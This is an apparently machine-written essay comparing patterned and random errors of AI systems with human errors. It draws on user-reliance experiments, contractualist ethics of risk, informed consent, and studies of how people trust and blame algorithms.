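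With these payments, a worker can earn more by knowing the pattern in Marvin's errors. If Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in 100 at random, a worker who always accepts gains 80 × 4 cents, loses 20 × 16 cents and earns nothing overall. If all 20 errors involve small circles, a worker who knows this can press the button for small circles, accept everything else and earn $3.20.

When Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a simple rule and right about all the others, workers' choices gradually approached the best possible ones. One worker learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then found that he was also wrong about small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and when the objects had more features.

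The researchers also made the errors less regular. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong about 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others. But when Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the others, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. Hardly anyone learned the pattern, though it was still strong. Workers also had less to gain from learning it, because accepting Marvin's label for an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

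Real users may learn less than these workers did. The researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably made learning look easier. The workers were also told at once whether they had chosen well, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may not find out about the mistake for years.

Users' knowledge of where a model fails can also go out of date. In related experiments, the same researchers found that people could do worse after an update to a more accurate model if it made new errors where they had learned to trust the old one. So although an overnight update can easily correct a systematic error, it can also make the remaining errors harder to avoid.

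### Teaching people a language model's weak spots

A developer can describe a machine's failures to users instead of leaving them to discover the failures themselves. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's weak spots had not made their answers more accurate. They judged whether a weak spot was worth teaching by its *coverage*, the share of all the model's errors that fall within it, and its *error ratio*, the number of wrong answers there divided by the number of right ones.

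The tumour example shows why a useful warning needs both numbers to be high.

| Warning | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses tumours of the rare type | 100% | No right answers |
| The program often misses tumours in people with the inherited condition | 100% | 100 ÷ 100 = 1 |
| The program sometimes misses tumours | 100% | 100 ÷ 9,900 = 0.01 |
| Human readers sometimes miss tumours in people with the inherited condition | 2% | 2 ÷ 198 = 0.01 |

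Stringham and colleagues looked for weak spots in models' answers to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. They counted a skill as worth a warning if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, accounting for 37.6 per cent of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11.2 per cent. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that a better model may have fewer weak spots large enough to warn people about. Automatic methods had mixed success at finding weak spots the researchers already knew about.

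In a user study, teaching people the model's weak spots helped them predict when it would fail but did not make their model-assisted answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know not to trust a model on a problem and still be unable to solve it. A patient who knows about the tumour program's blind spot is in the same position if no human reader is available.

Little of this research compares patterned errors with scattered ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on people working with AI, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error.

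### Three kinds of consent

A patient who signs a form allowing a computer to read a scan has given *actual consent*. It is *informed consent* only if the patient understands what matters to the decision, such as how often the program misses tumours and whether a person could read the scan instead. If the patient arrives unconscious, doctors may have to rely on *hypothetical consent*, meaning what the patient would have agreed to if asked.

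Hypothetical consent is a reason to think that the patient would not object, but it is not real consent, because the patient hasn't agreed to anything. The strength of that reason depends on how much the imagined patient knows. If all 10,000 patients knew only that the program misses 1 tumour in 100, as human readers do, they might all accept it. If they also knew their tumour types, 9,900 would be keener on the program and 100 would refuse it. A hospital that defends the program by saying that everyone would have agreed is relying on those 100 patients not knowing their tumour types.

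Human readers raise this problem less, which is a point in favour of random errors. Human misses depend on lapses of attention, so patients could learn everything about their own tumours without finding a reason to refuse.

### An error rate or a list of failures

Patients need at least the overall error rate, but people may not respond to it as strongly as they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, a fall of 6 cents. If participants had expected the same failure rates to continue, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20. Participants had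 to write their own instructions for the tool, though, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

The bids didn't differ significantly according to whether the failures involved the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in unhuman ways if they can clearly see where it fails. For example, nobody minds that calculators, which do arithmetic far better than people, can't hold a conversation, because everyone knows what they are for. The experiment doesn't establish their suggestion, since both patterns of failure were about equally easy to notice and no group saw errors scattered at random.

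A developer can describe how the program performs on particular kinds of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls these details *behaviour descriptions*. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues about a category of case from cues, such as an explanation, that come with a particular output. A doctor can use a warning about a category of case to decide whether to run the program.

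A warning about the rare type can help even a patient who can't find out their tumour type, because their doctor may know which symptoms suggest the rare type and keep looking after an all-clear. Developers should therefore disclose a known pattern whenever a patient or doctor could act on it, whether or not the law on warnings requires it. They can't warn about blind spots they haven't found, but they can list the tumour types they tested, so that patients know which types the error rate doesn't cover.

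If a language model's errors fall into hundreds of small groups, nobody will remember a complete list. A short warning that gives the overall error rate and describes the few groups that matter most would probably help more.

### Users and bystanders

In Bansal and colleagues' game, the worker who trusted Marvin was also the one who lost money. With the tumour program, the doctor is the *user*, who decides whether to rely on it, but the patient suffers if it fails. A patient who can ask for a human reader has some of a user's control, while a *bystander* has none. When Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads at school travel times, the children crossing in front of buses could not decline the risk.

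Suppose a company's driverless taxis often fail to detect people pushing bicycles after dark. A passenger who hears about this can take a different taxi, but someone with a bicycle can avoid the danger only by staying off those streets at night. The company would be wrong to withhold the warning, which might save lives. But to heed it, people who get nothing from the taxis must give up an ordinary activity so that passengers and the company can carry on. The warning may also shift blame to victims, since the company can say that an injured cyclist knew about the danger. If the taxis failed to detect pedestrians at random, no warning would help, but the company could not blame victims for ignoring one.

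Many people have some choice about whether a program assesses them but can't freely decline. A job applicant can keep a hiring program from reading their CV only by not applying. A patient whose local hospital uses the tumour program may have to travel 100 miles for a human reader. The harder it is for people to refuse, the less their agreement shows that they accept the risk of errors.

### Justifying a risk to each person

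A taxi company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so it has to justify the risk another way. One test comes from *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. So doctors who can either save one life or cure any number of mild headaches must save the life, because no single headache is as bad as a death. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes Rahul Kumar's description of the right principle as the one "most acceptable to the person to whom it is least acceptable".

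The test is harder to apply to risks. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a practice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1 per cent risk of death gives someone a hundredth of the complaint that certain death would. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by what happens to people, so whoever dies has the full complaint, even if nobody can yet say who that will be.

Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If actual outcomes count, they find it hard to justify most public policies, since even a useful road will kill someone. If only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up burdens and benefits.

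Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, uses an example much like the tumour scans. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of several vaccines. Rüger adds a version in which nobody knows the victims' names.

| Vaccine | What it does | Worst prospect for any child |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg for certain |
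| Hit-or-miss | Fails each child at random with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death |
| Genetic, names known | Fails 1,000 children because of their genes | Certain death |
| Genetic, names unknown | Fails 1,000 children because of their genes | A 1 in 1,000 risk of death |

Frick prefers the hit-or-miss vaccine to the paralysing one, and the paralysing one to the genetic one if the government knows the names. The main argument for this starts with a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the hit-or-miss vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to Ann and the paralysing one is worth 8, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the hit-or-miss vaccine. The same is true for every other child, so the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had.

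The human readers are like the hit-or-miss vaccine, and the tumour program is like the genetic one. As long as patients can't find out their tumour type, each faces a 1 per cent chance of a miss under either method. On the ex ante view, then, nobody has a stronger complaint about the program than about the readers.

Now suppose a blood test shows which type of tumour a person is prone to, though not whether they have one. It identifies 100 patients in whom the program is certain to miss any tumour. Each has a complaint against the program 100 times as strong as anyone's against the readers. Each of the other 9,900 would do better with the program, but by only 1 percentage point.

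The obvious solution is to send those 100 patients to human readers and everyone else to the program, which would leave about one tumour undiagnosed. The case is harder for the theory if the hospital can afford only one method for everybody. Suppose its readers are overworked and miss 300 tumours, while the program still misses 100. Before the blood test, the program is better for every patient. Afterwards, a strict ex ante contractualist would have to go back to the readers and accept 200 more missed tumours, because the 100 patients have the strongest complaint.

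Frick concedes that the theory can go too far. In one case, the money needed to rescue a trapped miner could instead make the mine safer for 1,000 others and prevent about 20 deaths. Frick thinks other moral principles should decide cases with so many lives at stake. Rüger replies that a theory has little value of its own if other principles must override it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

### A victim either way

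Ex post contractualists can object that if human readers and the program each miss 100 tumours, using either is equally hard to justify, both before and after the blood test. Human readers are also virtually certain to miss somebody's tumour, and that patient will be just as ill as one the program missed.

Frick replies that "we know that someone will die" differs in meaning from "there is someone whom we know will die". With human readers, no patient can complain in advance that the hospital has singled them out. Frick also thinks that the ex post view rules out too much. It implies that we should choose the paralysing vaccine, which would disable a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths, even though the hit-or-miss vaccine gives every child better prospects.

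The ex post view also makes a hospital's size matter in an odd way. Rüger suggests that ex post contractualists should consider how likely it is that there will be a victim. A large hospital is more likely than a small clinic to miss at least one tumour, so it would be harder to justify, even though each patient faces the same risk.

But the ex post view accounts better for compensation after harm occurs. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. Most people think the hospital owes more to the patient whose tumour it missed than to the others who ran the same risk, but this is hard to explain if each patient could complain only about a 1 per cent risk.

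### Whether knowledge should change a person's standing

Rüger mainly objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to what people happen to know. Suppose doctors test all the children to identify the 1,000 whom the genetic vaccine would fail, but a computer fault destroys the results before anyone sees them. On Frick's view, giving the vaccine would have been wrong if the results had survived but is acceptable now that they are lost, even though the same 1,000 children would die in either case.

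In another of Rüger's examples, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. An onlooker must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave the people inside slightly disfigured. If the onlooker can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will want to save Zeta, whose complaint is much stronger than anyone else's.

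If the glass is opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Suppose death is worth 0, full health 10 and life with the disfigurement 9.5. A shot at the ordinary box then gives each hostage an expected value of (25 × 10) ÷ 26, or about 9.62, while shots at the others give (10 + 25 × 9.5) ÷ 26, or about 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that right.

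Frick's partial reply is that people must make a reasonable effort to find out who is at risk. If a test to identify the doomed children would be very expensive, doctors may give the vaccine without it, "given justifiable limits on the resources" they can spend on each child. A hospital that skips a cheap blood test therefore can't defend the program by saying that each patient's risk was only 1 per cent. This requirement rules out deliberate ignorance, but it doesn't help with the lost names or the opaque boxes, where nobody has failed to look.

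An ex ante contractualist could instead say that only real chances weaken a complaint, not ignorance of something already settled. The hit-or-miss vaccine gives every child a real chance, while children with the wrong gene are doomed from the start. On this version, the program is worse than the readers even before the blood test exists, because the patients' tumours already determine whom it will miss. But Rüger doubts that such chances exist at the physical level, and if they don't, the readers' misses are settled in advance too. Frick thinks the distinction between real chances and ignorance makes no moral difference.

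Or the ex ante contractualist could accept the result. If the onlooker asked the hostages, all 26 would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, and it seems odd to refuse them all for the sake of one. Still, they would agree only because they don't know which box they are in, and one would change their mind on finding out.

In the tumour example, much of this disagreement disappears once the hospital can use what it knows. If it can identify the patients with the rare type, it can have a person read their 100 scans for £2,000 and find about 99 tumours that the program would miss. If it can't, finding those tumours means rereading everyone's scans for £200,000. The patients have the same claims either way, but the hospital has a much better excuse for not meeting them in the second case. Rüger's objection remains strong where knowledge makes no new remedy possible, as with the glass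 boxes.

### When a warning is enough

Suppose the hospital can't test for tumour type but knows which 200 patients have the inherited condition. It writes to them, explains the blind spot and advises them to pay £200 for a private reading. A quarter don't, because they can't afford it or never open the letter. About 25 of the 100 rare tumours then go undiagnosed, and private readers miss perhaps one more. The other 150 patients pay £30,000 in total. The hospital's own staff could have reread all 200 scans for £4,000 and missed about one tumour.

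The letter is honest, and a patient who understands it and stays with the program has given informed consent. But the hospital chose the program and could have dealt with its flaw cheaply. Instead, it has left patients to pay far more for a worse result. If it offered them a free human reading, the program would be easier to justify than human readers alone, because about one tumour would be missed in the whole group of 10,000 instead of 100. No affordable warning about the readers' random errors could prevent as many missed tumours.

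If the hospital has no human readers, patients with the condition must choose between no scan and a scan read by a program that has an even chance of missing a tumour. They would be sensible to accept the scan because it is better than nothing, but that doesn't show that the hospital was right to rely on the program alone.

Bystanders need more protection than a warning, because they never chose the machine and often can't avoid it. The company whose taxis overlook people pushing bicycles should slow the taxis down or keep them off certain streets after dark, and warn the public while it works on a repair. If it only warns the public, people pushing bicycles are worse off than if the taxis made the same number of errors at random, because they face all the danger and have to plan their evenings around it.

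## What the public tolerates and whom it blames

People who have to plan their evenings around a taxi fleet's known fault have an obvious complaint. Few experiments have tested whether people also dislike patterned errors that don't cause such inconvenience. Psychologists usually tell some participants that a machine made a mistake and others that a person made it, then compare their reactions. This measures how people feel about machines, but measuring how they feel about patterns requires varying the pattern while keeping the number of errors the same.

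### Equal errors in different patterns

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, varied both the pattern of the errors and their stated source. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a forecast of whether each would repay. They attributed the forecasts to either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the forecasts wrongly marked four of those eight as bad risks. Some participants saw errors about two men and two women, while the others saw errors about all four women who repaid.

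Participants rated how accurate, fair and understandable the forecasts were, and whether they would trust the forecaster with real loans. They judged the model more harshly than the analyst for identical forecasts, and the gap tended to be wider when all the errors affected women. They rated an analyst whose errors affected only women about the same as a model whose errors affected both sexes equally.

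This is the most direct evidence that people hold a patterned error against a machine more than against a person. But the pattern was sex discrimination, which most people condemn for reasons besides its being systematic. Errors on every loan above a certain size would have been just as systematic and might not have caused that reaction. The groups were also small, with about 45 people for each combination of forecaster and pattern. Women made up 57 per cent of those who judged the model and 35 per cent of those who judged the analyst, which could matter when the errors fall on women.

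The drawing-tool experiment by Anthis and colleagues used errors that did not involve discrimination. People bid about as much after the tool failed on simple diagrams as after it failed on complex ones. But both patterns of failure were systematic and no human drew any diagrams, so the experiment did not compare systematic errors with random ones or machines with people.

### When errors on one task affect trust on another

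*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) examined whether an AI's systematic errors on one task put people off using it for another. Its 611 participants, from the United States and Britain, played farmers predicting how much water two invented crops needed, given sunshine, temperature and wind. They received a hint for the easy crop, to ignore temperature and look mainly at wind, but had to work out a rule for the hard crop themselves. They studied 20 past results, made 10 practice predictions for each crop and then made 10 more for money, choosing each time whether to rely on themselves or the AI.

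About a third of the participants had an AI that predicted both crops as well as anyone could. The others had an AI that was equally good on one crop but made large systematic errors on the other. Anyone who cared only about accuracy should have ignored the errors on the other crop, a principle economists call *choice independence*. The researchers also varied the randomness in the crops' needs, which no forecaster could predict. It was either small and constant, or absent four times in five and large the rest of the time.

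| Crop the AI predicted well | Randomness | Use of the AI if it was good at both crops | Use of the AI if it was bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

People used the AI less for the easy crop, by 11 percentage points, if it was bad at the other crop. That difference is about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Using the AI less also made people's predictions less accurate, since the AI's predictions for the easy crop were off by about 3 points on average and the participants' own by 8 or 9.

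When the AI made errors on the easy crop, its use for the hard crop did not change significantly under one kind of randomness and increased under the other. The researchers had not expected the increase. Participants may have seen an AI that was bad at the easy crop and excellent at the hard one as a specialist, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

If doctors react as these participants did to the easy crop, they could distrust the tumour program even on the tumours it always finds once they learn of its blind spot. Some of the 9,900 patients whose tumours it would have caught might then get a worse reading. A warning that helps patients with the rare type could harm others unless it also makes clear where the program is reliable.

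The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether people object to systematic errors as such. An AI that failed on one crop also made more errors in total than one that failed on neither, so people may have been reacting to its lower overall accuracy. A fair comparison would need another AI with equally large errors scattered over both crops. The researchers did use two kinds of systematic error with the same average size. On the easy crop, the AI was wrong either by 10 to 14 points every time or by 24 points half the time. They found moderate evidence that people reacted more strongly to the constant error, but the randomness in the crops' needs differed too, so the cause is hard to isolate.

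### Generalizing from one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They varied whether an algorithm or a person made a mistake, not the pattern of mistakes. In one study, participants read a story based on real events about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated the likelihood that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get such calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

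| Participants | Kind of failure | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people representative of the US | Social security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 technology workers | Fraud detection | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
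| 201 parents and expectant parents | Family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

The researchers propose that this happens because people think algorithms are all much alike. The 502 online workers rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. Those who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalized just as much as those who scored badly.

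Another study, with 403 participants, counts against the simpler explanation that people expected algorithms to be worse from the start. Some participants also read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which had very little in common. Their average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who had not read this, and was no longer significantly different from the rating for a second person. If the cause were a general dislike of algorithms, the difference should have remained despite this information.

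Whether it is reasonable to generalize from one system's fault to another system depends on how likely the two are to share it. Suppose 1 in 5 benefits programs has a serious fault, and Arkansas's program has one. Kentucky is certain to have the fault if it uses the same program, but the chance remains 1 in 5 if its program is independent. If there is an even chance that the states share a program, the chance of a fault in Kentucky is 60 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2). The same reasoning applies to two clerks who learned the job from the same faulty manual, but an error one clerk makes after a bad night's sleep is no evidence about the other clerk.

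Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But systems from different suppliers can still make the same errors. The commercial systems that Toups and colleagues tested came from rival companies and failed together more often than chance would predict. Hearing that the suppliers differ may therefore reassure people too much. But people would be wrong to conclude that other models will repeat a language model's random slip.

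Because people generalize this way, it is hard to infer a moral view from their reactions. Someone who hears about one machine error and imagines thousands more may call it worse because they expect more harm. They are not comparing two methods with equal numbers of errors, and could agree with the equal-harm default if they believed the totals were the same.

### Reactions to visible mistakes

The best-known experiments on people's reluctance to use algorithms predate modern language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants forecast how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of air passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how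 the human had performed, and others saw both or neither.

People who had seen the model's forecasts, and so its mistakes, were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts, 83 per cent of whom had seen the model do better. Human forecasts about students had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's, and those about air passengers had nearly twice as much error. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test results, ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 across four studies. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

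Dietvorst and colleagues varied whose performance people saw, not the pattern of errors, and their participants were choosing how to earn a bonus, not making a moral judgement. But they mention that people may distrust algorithms because they expect a human forecaster to improve with experience and an algorithm not to. If so, people reject the model because they think it will repeat its errors. That belief was reasonable for the fixed formula in the experiments. It is less reasonable for software that a company keeps updating, though updates can also introduce new faults.

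Later studies found that the aversion has limits. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In two forecasting experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), the aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human's became larger. People turned against the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, which is sensible if their expectations are accurate.

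*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) again found harsher judgements of algorithms, but showed that they depend partly on which method is usual. The paper reports two studies with 1,199 participants in total. In the first, 594 Americans read about a college that tested its admissions process on 100 past applications. Thirty came from students who had failed to graduate, and either an admissions officer or an algorithm overlooked 16 of these. The researchers also varied whether the officer or the algorithm was the usual method, which they described as ten years old, used by 85 per cent of the industry and essential to the system.

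Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Usual method | Rating if the algorithm erred | Rating if the officer erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The difference fell from about 0.7 standard deviations to 0.3. Participants' recommendations changed more than their ratings, and when algorithms were the usual method, participants were biased against the human who erred. Some of this could be reasonable, because replacing something essential is disruptive whoever makes the mistakes. But an error about a student's prospects doesn't seem less serious because colleges have used the same method for ten years.

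### Acceptable error rates

Surveys of acceptable error rates cover the total number of errors, not their pattern. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) describe an AI that assessed knee arthritis and made its first known mistake about a patient at a Copenhagen hospital. The team didn't know how many errors to accept, so it asked the radiology department's staff. On average, the staff would accept errors in 6.8 per cent of cases from an AI and 11.3 per cent from a person. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that general mistrust of AI could explain the gap, and that an AI lacks the goodwill and likeability of a human colleague.

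A stricter limit for the AI could also be a safety margin. Suppose a program makes errors in 9 per cent of 500 test cases. Its true error rate could plausibly be from about 6.5 to 11.5 per cent, so a hospital wanting to be sure of staying below 11.3 per cent would need a somewhat better test result. This reason weakens as the hospital collects more data, and it would apply equally to a newly hired radiologist with a short record.

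The public may be less tolerant of errors by medical AI than physicians are. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) surveyed random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in 2025. They asked for the lowest acceptable *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients that an AI identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people that it clears. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, 45 per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the public replied. Respondents expected especially high accuracy in serious situations such as chest pain. Many members of the public wanted the AI to miss no cases, while physicians accepted a small margin of error.

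People who care strongly about AI may have been more likely to reply. The demand for no missed cases is also hard to interpret, because a program can meet it by telling everyone with chest pain that they may be having a heart attack. Physicians have to deal with the false alarms, which may be why they tolerate some misses.

The psychologist Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2021 that people wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than the average human driver, partly because most people think they drive better than average. A driver who expects to have half as many crashes as other people will see no benefit in a car that has 20 per cent fewer than average. Most of these drivers overestimate their own driving, and this reason for wanting safer cars doesn't show whether they mind the pattern of a car's crashes.

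### Distrust without blame

People can distrust a machine without blaming it. Longoni and colleagues cite 2021 research by Yochanan Bigman and others that found less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Bigman attributed this to people being less likely to see a prejudiced motive behind an algorithm's decision. In the loan experiment, Mok and colleagues found that people judged a biased model more harshly than a biased analyst. This need not contradict Bigman's finding, because participants rated the forecasts' fairness and the forecaster's trustworthiness, not how angry they felt. Someone may think a model is unfit to decide on loans and still be angrier with a person who discriminates against women.

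Results for cars also differ. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues of cars with both a human and an automated driver. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Another study it cites found more blame for automated drivers in every situation tested. Neither result concerns a pattern of errors.

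*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) supports Awad's finding in a different setting. Its four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, described a bank employee who assessed loans with either an AI or another person. The team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which member was responsible. Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility from 0 to 100.

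In every study, participants assigned the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the other team member was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. In one group, the employee's share was 66 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The researchers found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, so they held its partner responsible for questioning it. The researchers varied the partner and, in one study, the seriousness of the harm, but not the pattern of errors. They did not preregister the studies.

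If this carries over to hospitals, a doctor who works with the tumour program could get much of the blame when it misses a tumour. That would be fair if the doctor knew about the blind spot and could have ordered another reading, but not if the developer had kept the blind spot secret.

### Mock jurors

In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi tested how mock jurors react to a company that has weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, as many people believed Ford had done with the Pinto. Several hundred people read about car companies whose designs had led to deaths. They tended to punish a company more if it had made such a comparison, although a careful tunnel builder would have to make one too. Placing a higher value on each life didn't protect the company and could even lead to larger damage awards, apparently because it gave jurors a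 larger number to start from.

Viscusi varied what the companies had calculated, but not the pattern of errors or whether a machine made them. The results still suggest why systematic errors might cost a developer more in court. A developer who finds a blind spot, counts the patients it will affect and decides not to fix it leaves a record of having foreseen the harm. A hospital director seldom has such precise figures about the readers' lapses. But if jurors punish the calculation itself, developers have a reason not to look for blind spots, which is bad for patients.

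Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to assign fault for harms involving generative AI. Each considered two of four cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who answered enough factual questions about both cases correctly, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault at least once.

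The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript now disagreed.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
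| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions, and the third moved fault from the company to the victim and the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the third's.

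How often blame shifted to victims and users depends on which of these answers counts as neutral. If the neutral answer gives the AI's whole share to the company, 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI shifted some of its share to the victim or user. If the neutral answer increases everyone's share in proportion, the figure was 27 per cent, and the victim's share grew more than proportionally in only 13 answers. The lower figure is better evidence that people really changed their minds, because the second juror's answer may reflect only the need to make the shares add up to 100. Even some of the 27 per cent may have changed for other reasons, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

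Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the pattern of errors or compare the AI with a human, but they cite research by Valerie Hans showing that jurors hold companies to a higher standard than individuals. A company usually answers for a machine's mistake, while an individual may answer for a human one, so people who seem harsh on machines may partly be reacting to the company responsible.

### An experiment on the pattern alone

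A direct test could use the tumour example. Participants would read that either human readers or a program at a hospital missed 100 of 10,000 tumours. The misses would either have no pattern or all involve tumours with a certain texture, which is unrelated to sex, race or income. The harm, the cost and the hospital's responsibility for the readings would be the same in all four versions.

Participants would first estimate how many tumours the hospital would miss next year, so that researchers could tell whether people objected to the pattern or expected the program to make more mistakes. They would then say how much blame the hospital deserved, whether they would agree to have their own scan read this way, and whether the hospital should continue. These questions would be asked separately because people can distrust a method without thinking anyone is to blame.

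People who dislike patterned errors in general would judge the texture version more harshly, whether the errors came from the readers or the program. A dislike of machines would instead lead people to judge the program more harshly in either version. The common intuition about predictable machine errors seems to require a more specific view, that a pattern counts against the program more than against the readers.

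That kind of difference takes many participants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding one of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all. The loan experiment had 179, although each person gave ten sets of ratings, which would have made it more sensitive than that number suggests.

A second experiment should vary what the developer knew, because people who read that a program misses every tumour of one texture may assume that someone ought to have noticed. One group would read that no reasonable test could have revealed the problem, another that the developer skipped an available test, and a third that the developer found the problem and said nothing. If the pattern of errors affected judgments only in the last two groups, participants would be objecting to the developer's carelessness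 or dishonesty.

### What public attitudes prove

Philosophers often treat people's judgements about particular cases as evidence of what is right, as in the examples of the tunnel builder and the trapped worker. Such a judgement is better evidence if it survives accurate information and doesn't depend on something irrelevant. The tendency to judge machines more harshly does poorly by this standard. It shrank by more than half when Tariq and colleagues changed which method was customary, and the gap that Longoni and colleagues had found disappeared when they told people that the algorithms differed.

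This could mean that people are too easy on the human mistakes they are used to, rather than too hard on machines. When Tariq and colleagues made algorithms the usual method, the rating for the algorithm's errors hardly changed, from 5.01 to 4.91. The rating for the officer's errors rose from 4.23 to 4.60, which accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap. People seem to have excused the officer for using the usual method more than they condemned the algorithm for being new.

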